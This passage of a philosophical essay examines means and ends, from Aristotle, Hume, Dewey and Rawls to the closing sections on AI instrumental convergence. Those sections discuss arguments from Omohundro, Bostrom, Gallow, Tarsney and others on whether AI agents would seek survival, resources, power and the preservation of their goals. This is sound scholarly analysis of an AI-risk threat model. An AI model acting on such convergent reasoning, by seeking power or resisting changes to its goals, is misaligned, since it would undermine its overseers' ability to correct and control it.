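Aristotle then adds, at 1337b17–21, that it makes a great difference what a person does or learns something for. An action done for oneself, for one's friends or for the sake of excellence isn't servile, but the same action done for others will often seem so. His main example in the chapters that follow is music. He thinks children of free citizens should learn to play, because people who have never performed find it hard to judge performances, but should stop short of the showy feats of professional contests. He also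 notes that the poets never show Zeus playing the lyre himself.

Benjamin Jowett's translation has the free man acting "for his own sake", which in the Greek means for the man's sake, not the activity's. If someone mends his own roof, or a friend's, only to keep the rain out, the mending is a merely extrinsic goal, but it isn't servile by the standard of VIII.2. That passage is about whose purposes a person serves, while I.7 is about whether a person wants anything beyond the activity. A slave usually works for someone else's purposes and not for the sake of the work, but a hired violinist, who also plays for other people, may love playing.

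Aristotle had no single word for drudgery, in the sense of activity done only because something else requires it. Translators use "toil", "menial" and similar words for several Greek terms with different meanings.

| Greek | Basic meaning | Where it occurs | English versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ponos* | Hard effort, often painful | 1337b40 | "toil", "exertion" |
| *ascholia* | Lack of leisure, being busy | 1337b34 | "occupation" |
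| *banausos* | Like a manual craftsman, hence coarse | 1337b8 | "vulgar", "mean" |
| *aneleutheros* | Unfit for a free person | 1337b19 | "illiberal", "unfree" |
| *thētikos* | Like a hired labourer | 1337b21 | "menial" |
| *doulikos* | Like a slave | 1337b21 | "servile" |
| *anankaia erga* | Necessary tasks | 1278a10 | "menial occupations" |

Of these terms, only "necessary tasks" comes close to drudgery. *Ponos*, or toil, need not be drudgery, since an athlete may toil gladly. *Banausos*, *thētikos* and *doulikos* describe work by the sort of person who usually did it. Jowett's "menial and servile" translates words that more literally mean "like a hired labourer or a slave", and William Ellis's version of the *Politics* has "a servant and a slave". In a passage of III.5 that H. Rackham translated in 1932, Aristotle says that slaves do the necessary tasks for one person, while craftsmen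 and hired labourers do them for the community.

### The defence of slavery

Aristotle used these ideas to defend slavery. He claims that whoever can foresee things by thinking is naturally a master, that whoever can carry them out with the body is naturally a slave, and that the arrangement benefits both (1252a31–34, in Joe Sachs's translation). He notes that masters who can afford it hand the running of the household to a manager and take up politics or philosophy (1255b35–37). He even counts free manual workers as a kind of slave in III.4, where he points out that their name means people who live by their hands.

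Aristotle defended slavery roughly on the grounds that a good life requires leisure, that leisure requires somebody else to do the necessary tasks, and that some people are fit for nothing better. The defence depends on the last claim, which is false. Without it, the fact that somebody has to wash the clothes doesn't settle who should wash them, or why one person should wash everyone's. And if leisure matters as much to a good life as Aristotle thought, taking it away from someone is a terrible thing to do. In *Politics* I.4, he came close to admitting that the need for slaves depended on the tools available, remarking that masters wouldn't need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

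The ranking of occupations is also suspect. In *Democracy and Education*, the American philosopher John Dewey traced the split between liberal education and training for work to the Greeks, who based it on the division between people who had to work for a living and people who did not. Carpentry is unlikely to damage the mind. Greek carpenters probably had little time for anything else, and philosophers, who had plenty of time, wrongly attributed the effects of overwork to the trade itself.

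The grades of ends don't depend on any of this, and neither does the observation that two people can do the same task for different reasons. Leisure is still important too, and some recent writers have demanded it for everyone. Goldstraw (2024), in *Establishing a Political Claim to Leisure*, draws on Aristotle and Karl Marx to argue for such a claim, defining leisure as doing things one chooses as ends in themselves. Deng (2024), in *Aristotle and the Problem of Universal Accessibility in Leisure*, asks whether leisure of Aristotle's kind could be open to everyone.

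### Brixel's argument

Brixel develops the remark about compulsion into a theory of freedom. He asks what coercion, such as a mugger's threat, has in common with duress, where circumstances leave someone with only bad options. His example of duress, taken from Aristotle, is a sailor whose ship will sink in a storm, and drown her, unless she throws its goods into the sea. She acts intentionally, and she prefers losing the goods to drowning, so in one sense she does what she wants. But most of us would also say that she doesn't really want to do it, which raises the question of what "really" means here.

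Brixel answers that an extrinsic desire, such as the desire to clean a toilet, is a desire "only in a qualified way", because a person has it only through her desire for something else. Someone who cleans a toilet wants to clean it in the sense that she does it on purpose, but it sounds odd to say so, because she really wants a hygienic and attractive home.

The rest of the argument concerns autonomy, or self-determination. Brixel says that acting autonomously means expressing one's own will without qualification. The things a person wants for their own sake define her will, since they determine what she wants her life to be like. When she does something merely as a means, such as scrubbing only to have a clean home, she fulfils her will in the result, outside the activity itself. So a person does something autonomously only if she does it at least partly for its own sake.

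Brixel illustrates this with a call-centre worker, known only as T, who told an interviewer that he hoped his identity didn't come from what he did all day. Only the wages and a few colleagues to chat with kept him there. Brixel accepts that people who value their work for itself can do it autonomously while also needing the pay. But he doesn't think wanting an activity for its own sake is enough to make it autonomous, because addiction or brainwashing can distort such desires.

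This explains why threats make people unfree. There is normally no need to threaten someone who already wants to do a thing for its own sake, so people who act under threat are normally acting merely as a means to something else, as the sailor is. It also explains why we say that they are forced, even though the mugger's victim could refuse and die. They act only because their ends require it.

Brixel's main opponents are philosophers such as John Plamenatz, Gerald Dworkin and Harry Frankfurt, who hold, roughly, that people act unfreely when they act from a motive they would rather not act from. He responds with an example from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, in which a master orders a slave to hold his chamber pot. She calmly reasons that a dinner is better than a thrashing, and obeys. She has thought about her situation and believes that nobody should rail against what they cannot control.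 Since she doesn't resent acting from this motive, these philosophers seem committed to calling her free. Brixel finds this hard to take seriously. He argues that people resent coercion because it makes them unfree, so the slave's lack of resentment cannot make her free.

He is surely right about the slave, but a simpler explanation is that she is unfree because her master will beat her if she disobeys. Joseph Raz's theory of autonomy similarly requires that a person not be subject to another's will. Brixel replies that this condition doesn't cover the sailor, whom nobody is threatening. Raz also requires an adequate range of options, which the sailor lacks. But Brixel points out that nobody has an acceptable alternative to eating, and we don't normally eat unfreely. Brixel's own theory covers both the slave and the sailor, but how much this counts in its favour depends on whether they are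 unfree in the same way. Someone who thinks that storms limit our choices without making us unfree will not need a theory that covers both.

### Marx and the realm of necessity

Brixel finds the same idea in the third volume of Marx's *Capital*. Marx placed true freedom in "the development of human powers as an end in itself" and contrasted it with labour that people do out of necessity. His view of the good life was broader than Aristotle's, since he wanted people to exercise all their powers and not only to contemplate. *Marx on Leisure* finds that both men also treated leisure as an end in itself, and argues that Marx preferred productive activity in free time to idleness. Neither Marx nor Aristotle expected necessary labour to disappear, so on Brixel's view people can approach full freedom but not reach it.

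### Is a person unfree whenever she presses a lift button?

T could have paid his bills by working in a fast-food restaurant, so it seems wrong to say that he is forced to work at the call centre. Brixel replies that the job is still necessary for paying the bills, other things being equal, because T would not get paid if he had neither this job nor another in its place. In the same sense, a dropped match was necessary for a forest fire that a flamethrower could also have started. Brixel also describes a slave who must cook dinner and decides on stew. He thinks it would be absurd to deny that she is forced to cook the stew.

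This reply is less persuasive than the others. We can fully describe the case by saying that the slave is forced to cook and chooses to make stew. If a means counts as necessary whenever the agent would fail to achieve her end without it or a substitute, then almost every means that works is necessary, and the word loses much of its meaning. Brixel admits that he could instead defend the weaker view that T's work at the call centre is neither autonomous nor forced.

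Another objection concerns ends that people could easily give up. A rich banker who works only to pay for a trip into space hardly seems forced to work. Brixel says that the banker is unfree too, but to a lesser degree, because less of what she cares about depends on her job. In the same way, a threat to a person's life makes her less free than a threat to her stamp collection. Food and shelter matter so much because nearly everything else a person might want, including a trip into space, depends on them. Brixel accepts that the banker's work would be very unfree if she thought life barely worth living without the trip.

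The most obvious difficulty is that people do many small things merely as means, such as pressing the button in a lift, and nobody thinks of this as a loss of freedom. Brixel replies that it is one, but too trivial to matter. He compares it with the case of Phil Stallings, a spot welder in a car factory, who by his own count made 32 welds on each car, at 48 cars an hour for eight hours, which comes to 12,288 presses of his welding gun's button a night. It seems reasonable to call this unfreedom. Household chores fall in between. Brixel cites the sociologists Robert and Helen Lynd, who found that 61 per cent of working-class women spent more than nine hours a week washing and ironing before the washing machine, and 24 per cent afterwards. He counts this as a large gain in freedom.

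Stallings's job is bad, and part of the reason seems to be that he does it only for the money. But it is also monotonous and exhausting, and it keeps him standing in one spot all night. The brother who gives his sister penicillin has no interest in injections for their own sake, and a great deal is at stake for him, so on Brixel's principle he should be very unfree. Brixel might accept this, since he counts a patient who chooses life-saving surgery as acting under duress. Yet few of the brother's actions could better express what he cares about. Brixel could say instead that the brother is looking after his sister, which he does value for itself. But then the woman with the toilet could say that she is looking after her home, and whether she acts freely would depend on how she describes what she is doing.

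It is safer to conclude that doing something merely as a means has a drawback, which grows with the time it takes up. This matters for extrinsic goals that serve many ends, such as literacy. Aristotle says in VIII.3 that children should learn to read and write partly because this will help them acquire many other kinds of knowledge. A teenager might likewise study statistics because it would be useful in most of the careers she is considering. If she has no interest in the subject, Brixel's principle implies that she becomes less free as more of her possible futures come to depend on it. She can avoid this and still study statistics if she also likes understanding it.

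## Must every chain of reasons end in something wanted for itself?

A student may learn statistics to get a good job, and want the job for the money. Aristotle thought that such a chain of reasons cannot go on forever. He says in I.2 of the *Ethics* that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the process would run to infinity, "so that our desire would be empty and vain". Philosophers call this a regress argument because it tries to show that a series that might seem endless must stop somewhere.

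David Hume gave the best-known example in 1751, in the first appendix to *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he doesn't hate it on account of anything else. He might also say that he wants health because he needs it for his work, that he works for money, and that money is "the instrument of pleasure". Hume thinks it absurd to ask for a reason beyond that.

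### The argument step by step

Neither writer sets the argument out in full, but it needs something like these premises:

1. An agent wants something, such as exercise.
2. Whatever she wants, she wants either at least partly for its own sake or merely for the sake of something else that she wants.
3. If we follow a chain of things that she wants merely for the sake of the next, we must reach something she wants at least partly for its own sake, or go on for ever, or come back to something already in the chain.
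4. If the chain went on for ever, her desire for exercise would be empty.
5. If the chain came back on itself, her desire for exercise would be empty too.
6. Her desire for exercise is not empty.

Therefore the chain that starts from exercise reaches something she wants at least partly for its own sake. (A goal may serve several others at once, as health does for Hume's man. In that case at least one of the branches has to end this way.)

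Aristotle and Hume mention only infinite chains, so the premise about circles is an addition. The argument needs it because a circle of reasons has no end either. The main difficulty is what "empty" means. In an endless chain, desire is empty because each step gets all its appeal from the next, and no step has any appeal of its own. Desire isn't empty just because the agent never gets what she wants. People have worked all their lives for a peace they never saw, and nobody thinks their desire was empty.

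Some arithmetic makes this more exact. The usual way to value a plan starts from its last step and works back, and here there is no last step. Suppose that every step has an intrinsic utility of 0 and a 0.9 chance of leading to the next, and that failure is worth 0. Then

U(step n) = 0.9 × U(step n + 1)

If exercise is to be worth 10, the tenth step after it must be worth about 29 and the hundredth about 376,000, and the values must keep growing without limit. If there is any limit on how much the agent can value a thing, every step must be worth 0. Making each step certain to lead to the next doesn't help much. All the steps must then have the same value, but the chain doesn't determine whether that value is 0, 10, a million or some other number.

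This shows that an endless chain gives an agent no reason to care about its first step, but not that nobody could want things in this way. A woman might want each promotion only as a way to the next, and never ask what the promotions are for. Her ambition could be criticized as empty and vain.

Thomas Hobbes, whom Hardie (1965) quotes in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, seems to have thought that we all live like this. Writing in the seventeenth century, he denied that there is any utmost aim or greatest good, and described happiness as a constant movement from desire to desire, in which getting one thing is only a step towards getting the next. But if a person who lives this way enjoys each thing when he gets it, or enjoys the pursuit, then he wants something for itself. If he enjoys neither, it is hard to see why Hobbes should call his condition happiness.

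Hume tried to draw a stronger conclusion from the regress argument than Aristotle did. His appendix is about whether moral judgments come from reason or from feeling, and he concludes that reason can never account for our ultimate ends, which appeal only to our sentiments. The regress argument doesn't establish this. When a chain of reasons stops, the agent wants the last thing in it for no further *end*, but there may still be something to say in favour of that thing. The woman who keeps her grandmother's ring for its own sake can tell us why she keeps it, and even the man who hates pain could reply that we would understand why if we felt it.

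### Can the chain be a circle?

Aristotle placed bridle-making below riding because riders use bridles. Hardie points out that bridle-makers may ride to work, so each activity can serve the other. Similarly, engineers use techniques that mathematicians invented, and they help create the wealth and leisure that allow mathematicians to do pure mathematics. Hardie is criticizing Aristotle's tidy ranking of the crafts, but his examples also raise the question of whether two activities could justify each other with nothing else to support them.

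Suppose that riding has a 0.9 chance of leading to more bridle-making, which has a 0.9 chance of leading to more riding, and that nobody cares about either for itself. The value of riding must then equal 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, times itself, which is possible only if that value is 0. Now suppose that the bridle-maker enjoys each ride, and that the enjoyment is worth 2.

U(riding) = 2 + 0.81 × U(riding)

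This comes to about 10.5, the value of all the rides she can expect to have. Bridle-making is worth about 9.5 to her, though she takes no pleasure in it. Adding the 9.5 to the 10.5 would count the later rides twice. The loop gives her a reason to begin only if something in it has value of its own.

Many apparent circles are also loosely described chains. A man who works in order to eat and eats in order to work eats dinner tonight so that he can work tomorrow, and works tomorrow so that he can eat dinner tomorrow night. Because he will die one day, the chain ends at a dinner that serves no further purpose.

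A defender of circles could say that the activities in a good life support one another, and that the man values the whole pattern without valuing any single part of it. That may well be true of some people. But then he wants the pattern for its own sake, and his dinners and shifts are constitutive means to it, so the chain still ends in something wanted for itself.

### From many endpoints to one

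It is easy to take the regress argument for more than it is. Three claims need separating:

- Every chain stops at something the agent wants for itself.
- All of an agent's chains stop at the same thing.
- That thing is a distant goal, which the agent has settled in advance.

The argument supports only the claim that every chain stops. Two short chains adapted from Hume are enough to show that they need not stop at the same thing:

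```
exercise  →  health  →  freedom from pain

work      →  money   →  pleasure
```

Each chain has an endpoint, and the endpoints are different. In the same way, every bus route has a last stop, but it doesn't follow that all the buses in a city finish at the same one. Logicians write the difference as a change in the order of two phrases, "for every" (∀) and "there is" (∃). If c stands for a chain and e for an endpoint, then

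∀c ∃e (c stops at e) does not imply ∃e ∀c (c stops at e)

Hume rejected the claim that pleasure and freedom from pain are a single end and that people want everything else for its sake. That claim needs its own argument. Right after the two chains, he adds that people also want virtue for itself, "without fee and reward". In his second appendix he says that some passions drive us directly towards fame, power or vengeance, and that we enjoy getting them only because we already wanted them. "If I have no vanity, I take no delight in praise," he writes. He also asks what self-interest could move a mother who ruins her health nursing a sick child.

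In I.2 Aristotle says that *if* there is an end for whose sake we want everything else, and *if* we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then that end must be the chief good. The remark about infinity supports only the second condition, and leaves open whether there is one end behind all the rest. Critics have often suspected Aristotle of moving illegitimately from many endpoints to one, but Hardie too holds that he neither proves that there is only one such end nor need be taken as claiming to. In I.7 Aristotle twice allows for several. If there is more than one end of action, he says, these will be the goods we can achieve by action, and if there is more than one final end, we are looking for the most final of them. This suggests that he did not think he had already proved that there was only one.

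Aristotle came to believe in a single end, and Hardie thinks he confused two ideas in doing so. An *inclusive* end is a plan of life that includes the various things a person wants, according to how much they matter and what must be given up for them. A *dominant* end is one thing that a person wants above everything else. Hardie suggests Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as examples of dominant ends, and remarks that very few lives are like theirs. In his view, Aristotle should have said that happiness is an inclusive end, but usually said that it is a dominant one, namely philosophy. Hardie objects that even philosophy is not worth losing everything else for.

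Inclusive ends make it fairly easy to say that all chains meet. We only need to write "a good life" to the right of both lines in the diagram and draw an arrow to it from each. But pleasure and freedom from pain are parts of that good life, so the new endpoint doesn't help anyone choose between them until she has decided how much of each a good life contains.

### Would several final ends make a life incoherent?

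Walker (2015), in *How Narrow is Aristotle's Contemplative Ideal?*, gives Aristotle an argument, independent of the regress, for having one highest end. If someone has several ends that are all final without qualification, as Aristotle said happiness is, what she does for one will tend to conflict with what she does for another, so she will keep defeating her own most important goals. She cannot settle these conflicts rationally, even in principle, because she does not want these ends for the sake of anything further that could decide between them. Her choices about the whole shape of her life will therefore be arbitrary. Walker suggests that this is why Aristotle, in the *Eudemian Ethics*, calls it "great folly" not to organise one's life around some end.

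This is a real problem for anyone whose ends conflict badly, but Walker asks for more than a rational choice needs. Imagine a cellist who wants to play well and wants her daughter to be happy, each only for its own sake. One of her concerts falls on her daughter's birthday. To choose sensibly, she has to compare the two, but she doesn't need a third end that both serve. She can consider that she gives forty concerts a year and her daughter has only one birthday. Decision theory can also represent her choice, since a utility function can give weight to both ends.

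Walker could reply that her weights are arbitrary if they rest only on how much she happens to care. But in a footnote he considers a similar complaint against his own view, that a person with one highest end must still choose among many lower ones, and the highest end may not settle which. Walker answers that such a person's choices need not be capricious, because she can take account of her circumstances and her other ends. If that is enough for choosing among lower ends, it should be enough for weighing the cello against the daughter. He adds that arbitrariness matters more in the choice of ultimate ends, because it affects more of a life. That is true, but it is a reason to choose ultimate ends carefully, not to have only one.

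Having a single end doesn't prevent conflict. Hardie notes that a state devoted only to science might have to order an astronomer to leave his observatory and help maintain the conditions astronomy needs to flourish. He also thinks people can plan their lives by setting priorities among several aims, by giving those aims equal consideration, or even by deciding not to plan.

Even if Walker is right that a coherent life needs a single highest end, that would be advice about what sort of ends to acquire. The regress argument concerns what must already be in place for a person's present desires to make sense, and people who don't yet have a single highest end still have good reason to go to the dentist.

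### Endpoints close at hand

The thing wanted for itself at the end of a chain of reasons often isn't distant in time. The idea that it must be probably comes from picturing the chain as a stretch of time, with the last link furthest away. Someone who snatches her hand from a hot stove wants the pain to stop now. Hardie gives the example of a golfer who plays to win but doesn't feel he has wasted the day if he loses, as he would if winning were all he wanted. Winning is his target and can come only at the end of the round, but he wants the game for its own sake, and that started at the first tee. Hardie says much the same of crosswords, which he thinks would be a greater waste of time if we always managed to finish them.

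John Dewey went further and argued that ends exist for the sake of present activity. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he complained that moral philosophers still believed in fixed ends beyond action, long after natural scientists had stopped explaining an acorn's growth by the oak it was meant to become. He said that people really have "ends-in-view", which are consequences they foresee and use to guide what they are doing now.

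Dewey's own example is target shooting. People threw things and shot before they had anything to aim at. They noticed what happened, liked some of the results, and began to aim. Later they made special targets, because aiming at them made shooting more skilful and interesting. "Men do not shoot because targets exist," Dewey writes, and on his account the target is a means to better shooting. A sailor likewise steers by a harbour, but when he gets there he will start doing something else, so the harbour is as much a beginning as an end. Harry Frankfurt later argued, along somewhat similar lines, that having final ends is itself useful to people.

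Dewey also thought that ends should change as people learn what they involve. For centuries flying was only a pleasant fancy, and it became an aim when people studied how birds, which are heavier than air, stay up. The drawbacks of an end matter as much as the means to it. He compares someone who fixes on one consequence and ignores the rest to a man who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes that it is larger than the mountain behind it.

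*Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the process with a woman who likes ice cream but finds that it gives her a stomach ache. She imagines how it would turn out if she gave it up, took pills, or bought a lactose-free kind. She decides that the pills would be a bother and that the lactose-free kind tastes just as good, and from then on she wants the lactose-free kind. Her goal has changed, not just her means of reaching it, and she understands better why she wants what she now wants.

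The obvious reply is that she could not have revised her goal without caring about something else. She minds having a stomach ache, dislikes the bother of taking pills, and wants to enjoy what she eats. If she cared about none of these, learning about lactose would have given her no reason to change anything. The same point is part of the encyclopedia's own account of Dewey's theory, in which we test a value judgment by acting on it and seeing whether we value the consequences. Even a strict follower of Hume can accept this kind of revision. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines instrumentalism as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot, except where having an end affects how far we attain our ends. A taste for something that makes one ill is such a case.

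Dewey had accepted the regress argument himself. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he says that we could never stop asking what a useful thing is good for unless at some point something was good for itself. He writes, "Some goods are not good for anything; they are just goods." His examples are talking with friends, hearing a symphony, eating a meal and reading a book, and he says that a hungry child needs no account of what food is for. This may not fit with everything he wrote later about ends. Richardson (1998), in *Truth and Ends in Dewey's Pragmatism*, argues that Dewey struggled with the role of final ends for most of his career and never satisfactorily resolved it, though he thinks a solution is available that keeps the main themes of Dewey's philosophy.

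Dewey's emphasis on change still shows a limit to the reply. Whenever the woman revises a goal, she must care about something for its own sake, but it need not be the same thing each time. This year her dislike of stomach aches leads her to change what she eats. In ten years she may take up mountaineering, come to love it, and decide that some pain doesn't matter much. Inferring that a single end must have guided all her revisions would repeat the bus-route mistake.

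The regress argument shows, then, that an agent who has good reason to want anything as a means must want something that is not merely a means. She may have many such ends, and she may later give up any of them. Some may be as immediate as eating lunch, and some may be unspecific. Schmidtz's Kate, who wants a career but doesn't know which, could save money because she wants her later life to go well, whatever she turns out to care about. That wish is enough to end the chain of reasons that begins with her saving, even if she doesn't know what she will spend the money on.

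## Which extrinsic goals serve almost any end?

Saving money is a generalisable goal for Kate, unlike buying surgical instruments, because savings would be useful in most of the lives she might lead and the instruments would be useful in very few.

A generalisable goal helps with many of the ends an agent might have. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that claims about widely useful means require an account of what promoting a goal means. On the simplest account, something promotes an end if it makes the end more likely, as penicillin did for the sister's recovery. A generalisable goal also stays useful when ends change. Popularity at school may help a teenager get nearly everything she wants this year, but little of what she will want at thirty.

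The goal should also take little time, effort and money, and pursuing it should not rule out other ends. An army scholarship might pay for a degree in almost any subject, but it may commit the student to years of service afterwards.

### Four means and five ends

The table below lists four things a young person might pursue and five ends she might come to have. Each cell describes how much having the thing would help with the end, leaving aside what it takes to get the thing.

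| | Raising children | Composing music | Winning office | Curing a disease | Living as a hermit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Health** | Strong: small children are exhausting | Some: composers have worked through illness | Strong: so are campaigns | Some: research takes years | Strong: nobody is nearby to help |
| **Money** | Strong: food and housing | Some: free time | Strong: staff and advertising | Strong: a laboratory | Slight, nil or negative |
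| **Accurate beliefs** | Strong: which fevers are dangerous | Some: what a bassoon can play | Strong: what voters want | Strong: what causes the disease | Strong: which plants are poisonous |
| **Law licence** | Nil, apart from income | Nil, apart from income | Some: contacts and legal knowledge | Nil, apart from income | Nil |

The law licence scores badly. A lawyer's salary would help with raising children, but that help already appears in the row for money, and counting it again would repeat the mistake about the car keys. Having a licence does a composer no harm, but getting one takes years of study that she could have spent writing music. So a cell can be nil for having something but negative for pursuing it.

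For a different reason, the hermit has little use for money. She needs some at first, for tools and perhaps land, but a fortune would not help her and might attract relatives who disturb her solitude. Many religious hermits want poverty as part of their life, so giving up money is a constitutive means to their end. Anthony of Egypt, for example, gave away his family's land in the third century before he went to live in the desert.

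Health seems to serve the end in every column, but it would hinder some others. For example, a bad knee might help a conscript who wants the army to send him home.

Accurate beliefs also help with every end in the table, but each end requires different ones. Knowing which mushrooms are poisonous is useful for gathering food but of little use for winning an election. The habit of finding things out and the skill to do it carry over from one end to another, so truth-seeking is more generalisable than any particular stock of true beliefs. Accurate beliefs may not always help, since a candidate who knew how poor her chances were might campaign less well than one who overrated them.

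### Rawls's primary goods

The American philosopher John Rawls needed a list of widely useful goods, which he called primary goods, for his theory of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their talents, social class or religion, or even what they wanted from life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he used this "veil of ignorance" to make the choice impartial. But people who don't know their ends seem to have no basis for preferring one society to another. In his acknowledgements, reprinted in the revised edition (1999), Rawls says that Allan Gibbard's objections to an early version of the veil made a theory of the good seem necessary, which led to the primary goods.

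Primary goods are things Rawls presumed every rational person wants, whatever else she wants. His list contains rights, liberties, powers, opportunities, income, wealth and self-respect. People behind the veil of ignorance know that they have ends but not what those ends are, so they try to secure as much of these goods as they can. Rawls also counted health and intelligence as natural primary goods, which institutions affect but cannot directly hand out.

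Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz both objected in 1973 that this list favours individualistic plans of life. Income and personal liberty are more useful to someone with a project of her own than to someone whose idea of a good life requires a whole community to live in a certain way. Schwartz described a socialist who believes that having more than a modest amount of wealth would be bad for him.

Rawls had already said in his book that nobody has to accept a larger share than he wants. He answered these critics in *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), where he argued that wealth includes what churches and other associations control, and that a just society leaves people free to form communities with shared aims. He did not think fairness required primary goods to be equally useful for every way of life.

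This is a good answer for the hermit, who can give her money away. It is less satisfying for a woman who wants to live in a village where nobody is much richer than anyone else, because refusing her own share doesn't stop her neighbours from accepting theirs. She could found a commune with like-minded people, but that is much harder than saving money.

In a 1990 preface, Rawls called his original account of primary goods a "serious weakness" because it was unclear whether these goods rested on human psychology alone or also on a moral ideal of the person. He settled on the moral ideal and redefined primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens. This may well be better for a theory of justice, since a hermit can need the right to a fair trial even if she has no wish for it. But the revised list is no longer a list of what a rational person would want whatever her ends were.

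### Would any agent want the same things?

Rawls was writing about human beings in a society. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, made a broader claim about intelligent agents in general. They were thinking of future AI systems, which might have very strange ends. One might want only to maximise the number of paperclips, which is Bostrom's stock example, and another might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Both would do better if they survived, had more materials and energy, and knew more about the world. Bostrom added that both would try to keep their present goals, since an agent that stopped wanting paperclips would probably make fewer of them. The idea that agents with such different ends would share some of the same extrinsic goals is known as instrumental convergence.

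Bostrom defined convergent means as those that would make an agent more likely to get what it wants, across many different goals and circumstances, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take and he might well fail. An agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources.

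Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. One might reply that a superintelligent agent could get resources with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that this already assumes something about the agent's desires, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want.

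### Gallow's random desires

Gallow then tests directly whether an agent with unknown ends would tend to choose the means on Bostrom's list. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and draws her desires at random. Each way the world might turn out receives a number for how well it would satisfy her, and the draw meets three conditions:

- Before the draw, we expect the same number for every world.
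- A number is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it.
- Learning the number for one world tells us nothing about the number for any other.

Sia then chooses what to do by using these numbers as her utilities in the usual formula for expected utility. Gallow's descriptions of the worlds include what Sia does, so Sia may like or dislike gathering resources for its own sake.

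Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. If her only choice is whether or not to acquire a fortune, she is as likely to acquire it as not. When she has three or more options, some may be more likely than others to be her favourite, but with n options each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three options.

He does find three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. Suppose that the numbers for all the worlds come from the same bell curve, and that Sia has three acts to choose from. One leads to a single world for certain, and the other two each lead to one of four equally likely worlds. The certain act then has about a 40 per cent chance of being her favourite, and the others have about 30 per cent each. This is because an average of four random numbers is usually middling, so it is less likely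 than a single number to come first or last.

Sia also tends to make choices that leave her more options later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait and take one of nine others. If the strength of her desire for each of the ten prizes is drawn from the same distribution, today's prize has only a one in ten chance of being the one she wants most, so she will probably wait.

The remaining bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose Sia can either choose freely between *a* and *b* or first change her desires in a way that guarantees she will choose *a*. She could end up with *a* and her old desires, *b* and her old desires, or *a* and her new desires. Changing her desires is best only if the last of these has the highest number, and on the same assumption about the numbers, the chance of that is one in three.

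Gallow finds no such general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for having more choices later does not always favour survival. In his counterexample, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so, other things being equal, she will probably play. He also warns that a bias towards an act may not make it likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

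These results depend heavily on the numbers being independent. A composer who wants to finish a symphony would be about equally pleased to finish it in brown socks or black ones, but Gallow's method draws a separate number for each case. An end in the ordinary sense is a pattern across many worlds, such as higher numbers for the worlds where the symphony is finished. Independent random numbers seldom form such patterns, so Sia will rarely have ends like those in the table.

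When readers discussed a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, Gallow agreed that the way he spread probabilities over desires was the right target for objections, and asked what distribution the objector would use instead. The question is fair because any distribution assumes something about what agents want, and Bostrom's claim was supposed to hold whatever they want.

### Replies to Gallow

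Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the condition of independence. He requires only that the random utilities favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of preferences and almost never leave the agent indifferent to everything. He compares situations by the lotteries (sets of outcomes with their probabilities) that an agent could bring about from them. If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1.

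This supports several items on Bostrom's list, at least roughly. Survival normally adds to an agent's options, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get much the same result as if it had died. All-purpose resources such as money and energy also add options, and information that the agent can get without giving anything up never removes any.

Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly about what to count as an outcome. For Gallow, composing a symphony with savings in the bank and composing it without them are different worlds, and Sia might love one and hate the other. Tarsney can treat them as the same outcome reached by two routes. His approach suits merely extrinsic goals better, since someone with such a goal doesn't value the savings themselves. But Tarsney admits that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one range of options rarely contains all of another.

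He also proves that random agents would not reliably tend to follow any complete ranking of situations. To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a school assigns each pupil one of ten jobs by lottery, with one ticket for each job. Before the draw, a pupil may either remove one job's ticket or add two extra tickets for a job she likes.

If she dreads one job and would be equally happy with the other nine, removing the bad one guarantees her a good job, while adding tickets gives her an 11 in 12 chance of one. If she wants one job and cares nothing for the rest, adding tickets gives her a 3 in 12 chance, compared with 1 in 9 if she removes a ticket. We can't say which is more useful in general without knowing whether the pupils are easy to please. Tarsney makes a similar point about power. Nearly absolute power would tempt most agents, but in a world full of rivals, seeking power is risky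 and rules out some things people want, such as a quiet private life.

The claim that agents will try to keep their goals faces a separate objection. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require this. An agent who drops a goal no longer has it, so she isn't failing to take the means to a goal she has. This seems right about Kate, who wasn't irrational to stop caring about prestige. It is less convincing when someone is deciding today whether to take a pill that will change what she wants tomorrow, because she still has today's goals while she decides. Either way, keeping one's present goals is a poor example of a generalisable goal, because it protects the ends Kate has now against those she might come to have.

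### Useful or necessary?

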